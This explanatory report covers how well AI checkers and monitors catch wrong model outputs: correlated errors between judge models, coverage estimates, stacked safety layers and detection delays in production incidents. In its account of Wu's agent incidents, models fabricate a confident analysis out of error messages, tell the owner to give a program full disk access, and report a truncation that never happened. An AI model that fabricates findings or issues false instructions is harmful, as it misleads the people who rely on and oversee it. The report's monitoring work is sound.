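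One published example allows a rough calculation of coverage. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers. The smaller model was right on only 41% of the same questions in multiple-choice form. If it did no better without the options, the larger model accepted at least 30 of every 59 wrong answers, so its coverage was at most 49%. For a Llama model that was right on 51% of the questions and had 67% of its answers accepted, the same calculation gives a coverage of at most 67%.

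Both studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five accuracy groups and compared only pairs from different developers. The models in both studies are now old, but a recent benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), also found shared errors. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

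Voting is harder than detection, however. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so some other model disagreed with the best model on at least 83% of its errors. A program that held every disputed answer would catch those errors. It would also hold every correct answer that any of the other 14 models, including the weakest, disagreed with, and a clerk would have to settle every held answer.

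### Estimating the total from two checkers' overlap

If neither model can serve as the reference, the company might still hope to estimate the number of missed errors from the overlap between the errors two checkers find. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They mark a first catch, release it and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose checker A finds 60 confirmed errors, checker B finds 50, and 40 of these are the same. A has found 40 of B's 50, or 80%. If the checkers work independently, A should also have found about 80% of all errors, which puts the total at 60 / 0.8 = 75. In general, with nA and nB for the two counts and m for the overlap,

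N = nA × nB / m = 60 × 50 / 40 = 75

Together the checkers found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different errors, so their estimated joint coverage is 70/75, or 93%.

If there were really 100 errors, joint coverage was only 70%. This can easily happen if 25 of the errors are invisible to both checkers, for example because both models misread the same layout. Of the 75 visible errors, A finds 80% (60) and B independently finds two thirds (50), with an overlap of 40. The formula counts the 75 visible errors correctly but leaves out the other 25, so shared blind spots make the estimated total too low and the estimated coverage too high.

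The usual margin of error does not reveal the problem. For these counts, the 95% interval for the total runs from about 70 to 81, well short of 100. The company can't test for the problem with the same data either, because the three counts fit a total of 75 with independent checkers and a total of 100 with dependent ones equally well. A third checker helps to reveal dependence between pairs, but not an error that all three miss.

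The formula can also overstate the total if A and B overlap little, for example because A specialises in amounts and B in supplier names. For two language models that read the same document, an underestimate is much more likely, given the evidence on correlated errors.

Capture-recapture works better if a random audit replaces checker B, because how hard an error is to see doesn't affect whether its invoice is sampled. Suppose the checkers flagged 70 errors, and an auditor who examines a random tenth of all invoices finds 10 errors, 7 of which the checkers had flagged. The estimated total is then 70 × 10 / 7 = 100. Ten errors are too few for a precise estimate, but errors that both checkers tend to miss no longer bias it unless the auditor tends to miss them too.

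### Multiplied safety layers

Designers make the same mistake when they multiply the miss rates of several layers. Three checkers that each catch 80% of errors would together miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, if they were independent. Of 300 errors, 2 or 3 would get through. The correct calculation uses conditional probabilities:

P(all miss) = P(1 misses) × P(2 misses | 1 missed) × P(3 misses | 1 and 2 missed)

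The errors that remain after one checker are usually harder than average. If the second checker catches only 40% of them and the third catches 20% of what remains, the three together miss 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 9.6%, of all errors, and 29 get through. The designer therefore has to measure each checker's coverage on the errors that earlier checkers missed.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* shows in its numerical appendix how much conditional probabilities matter, using illustrative figures for a service robot that visits people in their rooms. One layer checks the robot's plan against instructions and rules, another checks that the robot may work in its surroundings, and a third controls its movements. The layers hold with probabilities of 95%, 90% and 92%, which multiply to 78.7% for the whole system. If the surroundings layer holds in 94%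 of the cases where the plan layer holds, and the movement layer in 96% of the cases where both hold, the result is 85.7%.

Here all three layers have to hold, so dependence between them reduces the number of spoiled runs by making failures coincide. The same dependence increases the risk when layers are meant to back each other up. The figures imply that the first two layers fail together in 4.3% of cases, against 0.5% if they were independent. A designer who relied on each to catch the other's failures and multiplied their failure rates, 5% and 10%, would underestimate the risk more than eightfold.

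The appendix is inconsistent about this overlap. For another formula, it assumes that each pair of layers fails together in 2% of cases, less than half the rate its conditional probabilities imply for the first two layers. It presents that formula as a lower bound on safety, but the formula is an upper bound because it omits a correction for cases in which all three layers fail. It gives 83.0%, while the exact value under the same assumptions is 82.6%.

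### What reduces the overlap

Switching to a different model family helps only a little. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the set of 349 models, a shared company and a shared base architecture together add about 14 points to the rate at which two models give the same answer when both are wrong, raising it from roughly 40% to 54%. Even without either, the rate is about three times what random choice would give. On the other set, a shared company adds only 2 points, while replacing both models with ones that are one standard deviation more accurate adds about 13. The more accurate pair makes fewer errors in total, but when both models are wrong, their answers are more likely to match.

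Giving the judge different evidence has a much larger measured effect. In the catalogue study by Dip and colleagues, showing the same judge model the results of extra queries cut wrong answers from 70.8% to 6.1% of runs. The queries were designed to expose the faults injected in that comparison, so the gain elsewhere will probably be smaller. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends using better models or grounding answers in sources rather than relying on consensus.

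Executable checks don't share a model's misconceptions, but they catch only the errors they test for. The format check in the study by He and colleagues, for example, caught none of the false facts. A check can also inherit the model's errors through its inputs, as the arithmetic rule does when the agent copies all three amounts from an old invoice. Comparing the total with the purchase order in the company's own database avoids this, because the order doesn't come from the model's reading of the page. The company should add this comparison before it pays for a second model.

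### Labels needed to estimate the overlap

To measure the overlap, someone has to label a random sample of the outputs on which both models agree, since the shared errors are among those. In the opening example, the models disagree on 420 invoices, which clerks review anyway, and agree on 9,580, of which 90 are wrong. An auditor who checks 1,000 of the agreed invoices can expect to find about 9 errors. Finding 9 would give an estimate of 86 shared errors and 71% coverage, with a 95% interval for coverage from 56% to 84%. Halving the width of the interval would require checking about 4,000 invoices, which would take 133 hours at two minutes each.

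The auditor must work from the invoice and the purchase order without seeing the models' answers, or their agreement may influence the label.

The result holds only for that pair of models on that mix of invoices. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating every combination of model and judge against ground truth, because coverage can vary widely between pairs. In the 1986 experiment, version 3 had near-zero coverage of one program and full coverage of another. The company also needs more labelled invoices as the pair improves. To show with 95% confidence that two models give the same wrong answer on at most one invoice in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 labelled invoices without such an error, the same number needed to show that error rate for a single model. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the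 reliability required of life-critical software, no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently.

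## Production incidents: how long wrong outputs went unnoticed

If both models misread an invoice, the company may not learn of the mistake until the supplier complains, weeks after the payment. A coverage figure alone doesn't show whether errors are found in minutes or in months. The best evidence on detection time comes from incidents in production systems whose operators published a timeline.

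### Latency in hours and in steps

Analysts can measure detection latency in hours or in agent steps, and a delay that is long by one measure can be short by the other. Suppose an agent looks up the wrong purchase order at step 3 and releases the payment at step 12. If the run takes 90 seconds, a monitor that checks the logs every ten minutes will usually be too late, even if it never misses an error. If the agent instead waits overnight for approval after step 4, a clerk who spots the mistake in the morning is in time to stop the payment. The latency is then ten hours but only one step.

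Steps are the better unit for measuring how long a wrong output went unnoticed when the harm comes from what the agent does next, while clock time is better when the harm builds up without further action, as when a wrong price stays on a website.

The deadline decides which errors count as detected. Suppose 100 dangerous errors come to light as follows:

| When someone or something detects the error | Errors | Coverage with this as the deadline |
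|---|---|---|
| Before the next action that depends on it | 40 | 40% |
| Later in the run | 30 | 70% |
| After delivery of the result | 20 | 90% |
| Never | 10 | |

Coverage is 40% if the agent's next action does the harm, for instance by deleting a file. It is 70% if the harm begins with delivery, and 90% if the company can still undo the result afterwards, for instance by recalling a payment. With L for the latency and d for the deadline,

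DC(d) = P(L ≤ d)

where an error that nobody ever finds has an infinite latency. A single coverage figure is one point on this curve, which hardware engineers read at the process safety time.

### Eight weeks in one agent runtime

Wu documented 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 in a personal-assistant agent. The agent runs about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac, uses models from eight providers and sends digests and analyses to its owner through messaging apps. Wu included an incident if it reached production, continued for some time while every automatic indicator stayed green, and ended with a full written analysis. Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice.

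| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Time unnoticed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the operating system or other software | 1 | Hours to weeks | An invalid character stopped the monitoring script for 7 days |
| Wrong assumption about the deployed system | 4 | Days | A program looked for a file in the wrong places and ran without its filter for 5 days |
| Error message lost or stripped of its cause | 5 | Hours to days | A digest failed on two days, and the alert did not mention the exhausted quota behind it |
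| Fabrication from corrupted input | 4 | Hours to days | A model turned error messages into an industry analysis |
| Skipped operating step or blocked diagnosis | 8 | Up to 60 days | Backups to an external disk failed |

These detection times are approximate. Wu gives the overall range as 13 hours to 60 days, but also describes a 9-hour outage. One fabricated weekly review passed casual inspection for weeks, although the range given for its class is hours to days. The 60 days also seem to include several weeks when the owner already knew that the backups were failing and was testing explanations. Those weeks should not count towards detection latency, because the failure had already been noticed.

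Many of the 22 incidents were missing outputs or failed background jobs. The four fabrications are the closest to semantic errors. The best documented one occurred in a nightly job that uses language models to extract signals from about 290 notes and then combine them. A malformed character cut one request short, and the model service returned an HTTP 400 (bad request) error. A logging function wrote the error message to the channel that carried the extracted signals, so the program cached it as if it were a finding. The model that combined the signals then wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to the owner as a routine digest.

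The error message would have been far easier to catch while it was still in the cache, where a simple search for HTTP codes would have found it. Once the model had turned it into an analysis, a checker would have needed to know whether Hugging Face really had a crisis. The most important fix was a single operator that sends log messages to a separate channel.

In another incident, the program stored a system alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model told the owner to give a system program full access to the disk. The latency of such an error depends on whether it is measured from when the alert entered the history or from when the model wrote the false instruction. Measuring from the false instruction fits the definition of a semantic error, but measuring from the alert includes the time a check would have had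 to prevent the error.

According to Wu, people discovered roughly 70% of the silent failures by reading the output, for instance because a digest looked shallow. The system's 4,286 unit tests found almost none. But a failure that a test caught never became a silent incident, so the tests may have caught hundreds of other errors, and the 70% doesn't measure the coverage of a human reader.

The same selection affects Wu's review of the first 15 incidents. The checks in place beforehand could not have fully caught any of them and could have given partial warning of only two. Guards added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13 (87%), but their developers wrote them knowing about those incidents. Neither result estimates coverage of new errors.

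Wu provides good evidence that a working system's own checks can fail silently. In one case, 67 checks had run empty code for months and passed every time. The owner discovered this by deliberately introducing a fault that a new check should have caught and seeing no alarm. A daily review by a language model found real problems, including a fabrication, but also reported a truncation that had not happened.

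The study covers one system with one owner. The owner classified the incidents together with Claude, the Anthropic model that helped build the system and drafted the paper, and no independent annotator checked their work. Wu acknowledges that the owner may be unusually attentive. In a system whose users rarely read the output closely, similar errors would probably go unnoticed for longer.

### Three bugs at a model provider

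A company that buys access to a model also depends on the provider to notice its own faults in running the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

| Bug | Start | Fix or rollback | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs | 5 August | 4 September | 30 days |
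| A misconfiguration made unsuitable characters likely, such as Thai ones in an English answer | 25 August | 2 September | 8 days |
| A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most probable token | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | 9 to 18 days |

The first bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. A user's later requests tended to go to the same server. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted during this period. The rate per request can therefore greatly understate the share of users a fault affects.

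Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately link them to the load-balancing change, so they probably identified the routing bug between 24 and 30 days after it began. If the first complaints counted as detection, the latency would be days, but nobody knows whether this bug caused them.

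An incident's duration also differs from how long each wrong answer in it went unnoticed. Suppose traffic was constant and the misrouted share was 0.8% for the first 24 days, then averaged 5% (an invented figure) for the last six. About 61% of the misrouted requests would then fall in those six days, and the median one would come about five days before the fix. Users would have acted on most of these answers long before the bug was fixed, so finding it prevented further errors but did little about the earlier ones.

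Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed problems that users saw. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the finished task may show no change. The company relied on noisy evaluations and did not run them continuously on its production systems, where the misrouting occurred. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

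This information isn't enough to calculate the evaluations' coverage. Even the share of misrouted requests that received a wrong answer is unknown, because the 0.8% counts requests sent to the wrong server, and some of those answers may have been correct.

### Similar reports from 2026

The same pattern recurred the next spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces a new round of complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

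- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. It reversed this after 34 days.
- On 26 March, it released a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. A bug caused the deletion to recur on every later turn. The fix came after 15 days.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. It removed the instruction after 4 days.

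According to Fortune (2026), several customers said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool unusable for complex engineering. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments then hid it from the engineers, who took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

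The first change was a deliberate trade-off. In Anthropic's tests, it had slightly lowered performance and greatly shortened waiting times, which the company considered acceptable until users objected. Whether the change counts as a 34-day failure or a design choice depends on whose standard applies.

Complaints can be a poor guide to the size of a fault. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Codex team spent a week looking for the cause of rising complaints about its programming agent. The team found no single large cause but several smaller ones, including slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. In May 2026, OpenAI acknowledged two bugs that had made GPT-5.5 worse in Codex over the previous 48 hours, according to AIScroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (2026),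 a secondary source.

People notice obvious failures much sooner. OpenAI (2026) reports that a network failure began causing errors in ChatGPT and other services at 7:44 a.m. Pacific time on 23 July 2026. Based on the time BTW Media gives, the company opened a public incident 52 minutes later, though its engineers may have known earlier.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) makes a larger comparison using Microsoft's records up to February 2024. People rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, against 13.7% in other cloud services. Part of the gap may reflect the immaturity of the AI services, almost half of which were still in development or preview. Stricter alarm thresholds alone do not explain the gap, because the monitors for AI services also raised more false alarms (11.0%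 against 3.8%). Among the high-severity incidents, 14.5% involved faulty model output, which users often reported.

### Why incident logs understate latency

All these timelines describe failures that somebody eventually found. Pandey and Singh (2026) argue in *FailureAtlas* that silent failures persist because nothing triggers an alert, an investigation or a written report. They found one such failure in a gateway, a program that passes requests to several model providers. Two processes handling the same conversation each read its history, added a turn and saved the result, so the second to save erased the turn the first had added. Every request reported success. The researchers noticed only because they happened to be measuring how consistently the model stayed in character.

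A log is also missing errors that people will find later. Suppose the invoice agent makes 100 dangerous errors a month. Staff find 50 of them in the same month, 20 in the next month and 10 in the month after that. They never find the other 20. If the company closes its log at the end of March, it contains the following errors:

| Month of the error | Found in the same month | Found one month later | Found two months later | Total in the log |
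|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50 | 20 | 10 | 80 |
| February | 50 | 20 | Not yet | 70 |
| March | 50 | Not yet | Not yet | 50 |

The log has 200 errors, and staff found 150 of them, or 75%, in the month they occurred. The true share is 50%.

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with times until an event, can correct part of this gap. The analyst works backwards from the longest latency. Of the January errors found within three months, staff had found 70 of 80 within two. Of the January and February errors found within two months, they had found 100 of 140 in the first. The share found in the first month, among all errors that come to light within three, is therefore

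70/80 × 100/140 = 62.5%

This matches the true value, 50 out of 80. Epidemiologists used the same approach in the 1980s to estimate the incubation period of AIDS from patients infected by blood transfusions, who entered the records only when they fell ill.

The method requires the date each error occurred, because the company could not sort errors into the rows of the table if it knew only when staff found them. The method also assumes that staff find errors equally fast throughout the period. That assumption would fail for Wu's runtime, because the owner kept adding checks during the eight weeks.

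No such correction can account for the errors that staff never find. The log would look the same if the agent made 80 errors a month and staff found all of them within three months. To tell these cases apart, the company has to audit a random sample of January's remaining invoices. If the audit shows that about 20 errors remain, coverage is 50% by the end of January, 70% by the end of February and 80% by the end of March.

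"Right-truncated" is a more exact term for the runtime's latencies than Wu's "right-censored". A latency is censored when the analyst knows that an error exists but not how long it will take to detect. For example, if testers plant 100 errors and the checker has found 70 when the test ends after a week, the other 30 have latencies of more than a week. The Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard method in medical studies, can use those 30. It can't use the errors missing from truncated data, because nobody knows they exist and they have no entries.

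A system's log also cannot contain a latency longer than the system has been running. Wu's runtime went into production in early March and the last incident dates from 2 June, so the longest possible latency was about 13 weeks. The recorded maximum of 60 days is therefore weak evidence of how long the worst errors last.

### Noticing a higher error rate

Finding one wrong output and noticing that errors have become more frequent are separate tasks. A Thai word in an English answer shows that something is broken, but a wrong invoice total shows only that the agent made a mistake, which it does in a few percent of cases anyway. To notice a rise in errors, the company has to label outputs as right or wrong regularly and compare the error rate with its usual level.

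Suppose the usual rate is 2% and the company wants to detect a rise to 3%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. With p₀ for the old rate and p₁ for the new one, the number of labelled outputs it needs is

n = (1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The result is about 1,400 outputs. An auditor who labels 50 a day needs 28 days. A smaller rise takes much longer to detect:

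| Rise in the error rate | Labelled outputs needed | Days at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 2.5% | 5,200 | 105 |
| 2% to 3% | 1,400 | 28 |
| 2% to 4% | 390 | 8 |

These numbers assume that the company knows its usual error rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from an earlier sample of the same size, it needs about 3,000 labelled outputs from each period. Labelling mistakes also increase the number needed. If auditors catch 95% of errors and wrongly reject 1% of correct outputs, the company needs about 2,200 outputs instead of 1,400 to detect the same rise from 2% to 3% when it knows its usual rate.

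The calculation helps explain why Anthropic's routing bug was hard to see at first. If the usual error rate was 2% and half of the misrouted requests received wrong answers, a misrouted share of 0.8% would raise the error rate to about 2.4%. Detecting that increase would take about 8,100 labelled answers. When the misrouted share peaked at 16%, the error rate would have been about 10%, and a day's sample of roughly 50 labelled answers would usually have been enough to detect it.

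Small drops in quality are also hard for independent trackers to detect. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a service that runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day. If the pass rate is near 50%, chance can move a day's score by about 14 percentage points in either direction. In its April 2026 investigation, Anthropic found that the instruction to keep answers short lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. If that means 3 percentage points, a tracker with 50 independent tasks a day would need about 34 days to detect the drop, but the instruction was in place for only four. Repeating the same tasks every day reduces the noise somewhat, because some of them are always easy and some always hard.

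Waiting until the end of each 28-day period also delays detection if the error rate rises partway through. A cumulative sum chart, a method from factory quality control, updates after every label. To detect a rise from 2% to 3%, each error adds ln(0.03/0.02), or 0.405, to a running score, and each correct output subtracts ln(0.98/0.97), or 0.010. The score never goes below zero, and an alarm sounds when it reaches a chosen limit. With a limit of 3 and 50 labels a day, the alarm would come about 20 days after the rise on average, and false alarms would occur about every seven months. A higher limit makes false alarms rarer but delays detection.

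A company can avoid the cost of labels by tracking how often its checker raises an alarm. The invoice checker flags 4.4% of payments. If the agent's error rate rose from 3% to 4% and coverage stayed at 81%, the checker would flag about 5.2%. The company would need more than 4,000 payments to notice the difference, or over five weeks at its usual volume. The alarm rate would not change if the checker could not detect the additional errors, and it could rise because of false alarms alone.

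The error rate may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Evaluation Blindness (2026)* cites a case in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the variety of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. If the harm came from that loss of variety, labeling more outputs for accuracy would not have helped detect it.

### Records that date an error

To measure how long an error went unnoticed, a company has to work out afterwards when the error began. It can often do this only if it kept the right records from the start.

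| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The full input as the model received it, with earlier turns and tool results | Whether the fault was already in the input |
| The output, with its time and step number | When the latency began |
| Versions of the model, prompt, settings and surrounding program | Which change introduced the fault |
| The server and hardware that handled the request | Whether only part of the traffic had the fault |
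| The result of every check, including checks that did not run | Whether a checker could have caught the error |
| Later actions that used the output | Whether detection came before the deadline |
| Times of the first alarm, first complaint and confirmation | When the latency ended |

The first record has to contain what the model received. In the Claude Code bug of March 2026, each request included an instruction for Anthropic's API to discard all but the latest block of reasoning. A conversation log kept on the user's side could therefore look complete even though the model did not receive most of its earlier reasoning.

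Hardware records help when a fault affects only some servers. Tibo reports that a new feedback command let the Codex team trace a problematic conversation to the exact hardware that processed it. The team also compared the raw tokens that software versions from several months sent to the model. It found two extra line breaks and concluded that they made no difference.

Records of checks should distinguish a clean result from a check that could not run. While Wu's backups were failing, the operating system also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results. For weeks, the analysis recorded these empty results as normal. The owner's tools now mark refused access as a separate outcome.

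If the company has kept the input, it can also look for when an error began by rerunning the input on older versions. Each comparison halves the range, so searching 16 stored versions takes about four comparisons if the fault has persisted since it appeared. If the model's answers vary, each version must be run several times. The search works only if the old versions are still available and the version label records the relevant change. In the three bugs of 2025, the provider changed its servers and software while the model kept the same name.

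A customer can partly make up for this by running a fixed set of invoices every day and storing the results. A fault then started between the last good run and the first bad one. A daily run can still miss a rare fault. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, a run of 50 invoices has only about a 33% chance of including an affected request.

Published dates can be uncertain by a day or more. For the compiler bug, Anthropic gives both 25 and 26 August as the date of the change. Its status page, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), first gave the dates as 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models only on 12 September, according to its *Model output quality* (2025). A one-day discrepancy hardly matters for an incident that lasted weeks, but it would determine whether an error counts as detected when the deadline is a same-day payment.

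A company can measure how long an error went unnoticed only if its records go back to when the error began. If it deletes records after 30 days, it cannot date the start of an error that lasted 60. Keeping records longer conflicts with privacy, since inputs may contain customers' names, bank details or medical information. A company can keep times, versions and check results for a long period and delete most of the text sooner, but it needs to keep the full text of at least a random sample, because an auditor cannot tell whether an old output was wrong without its text.
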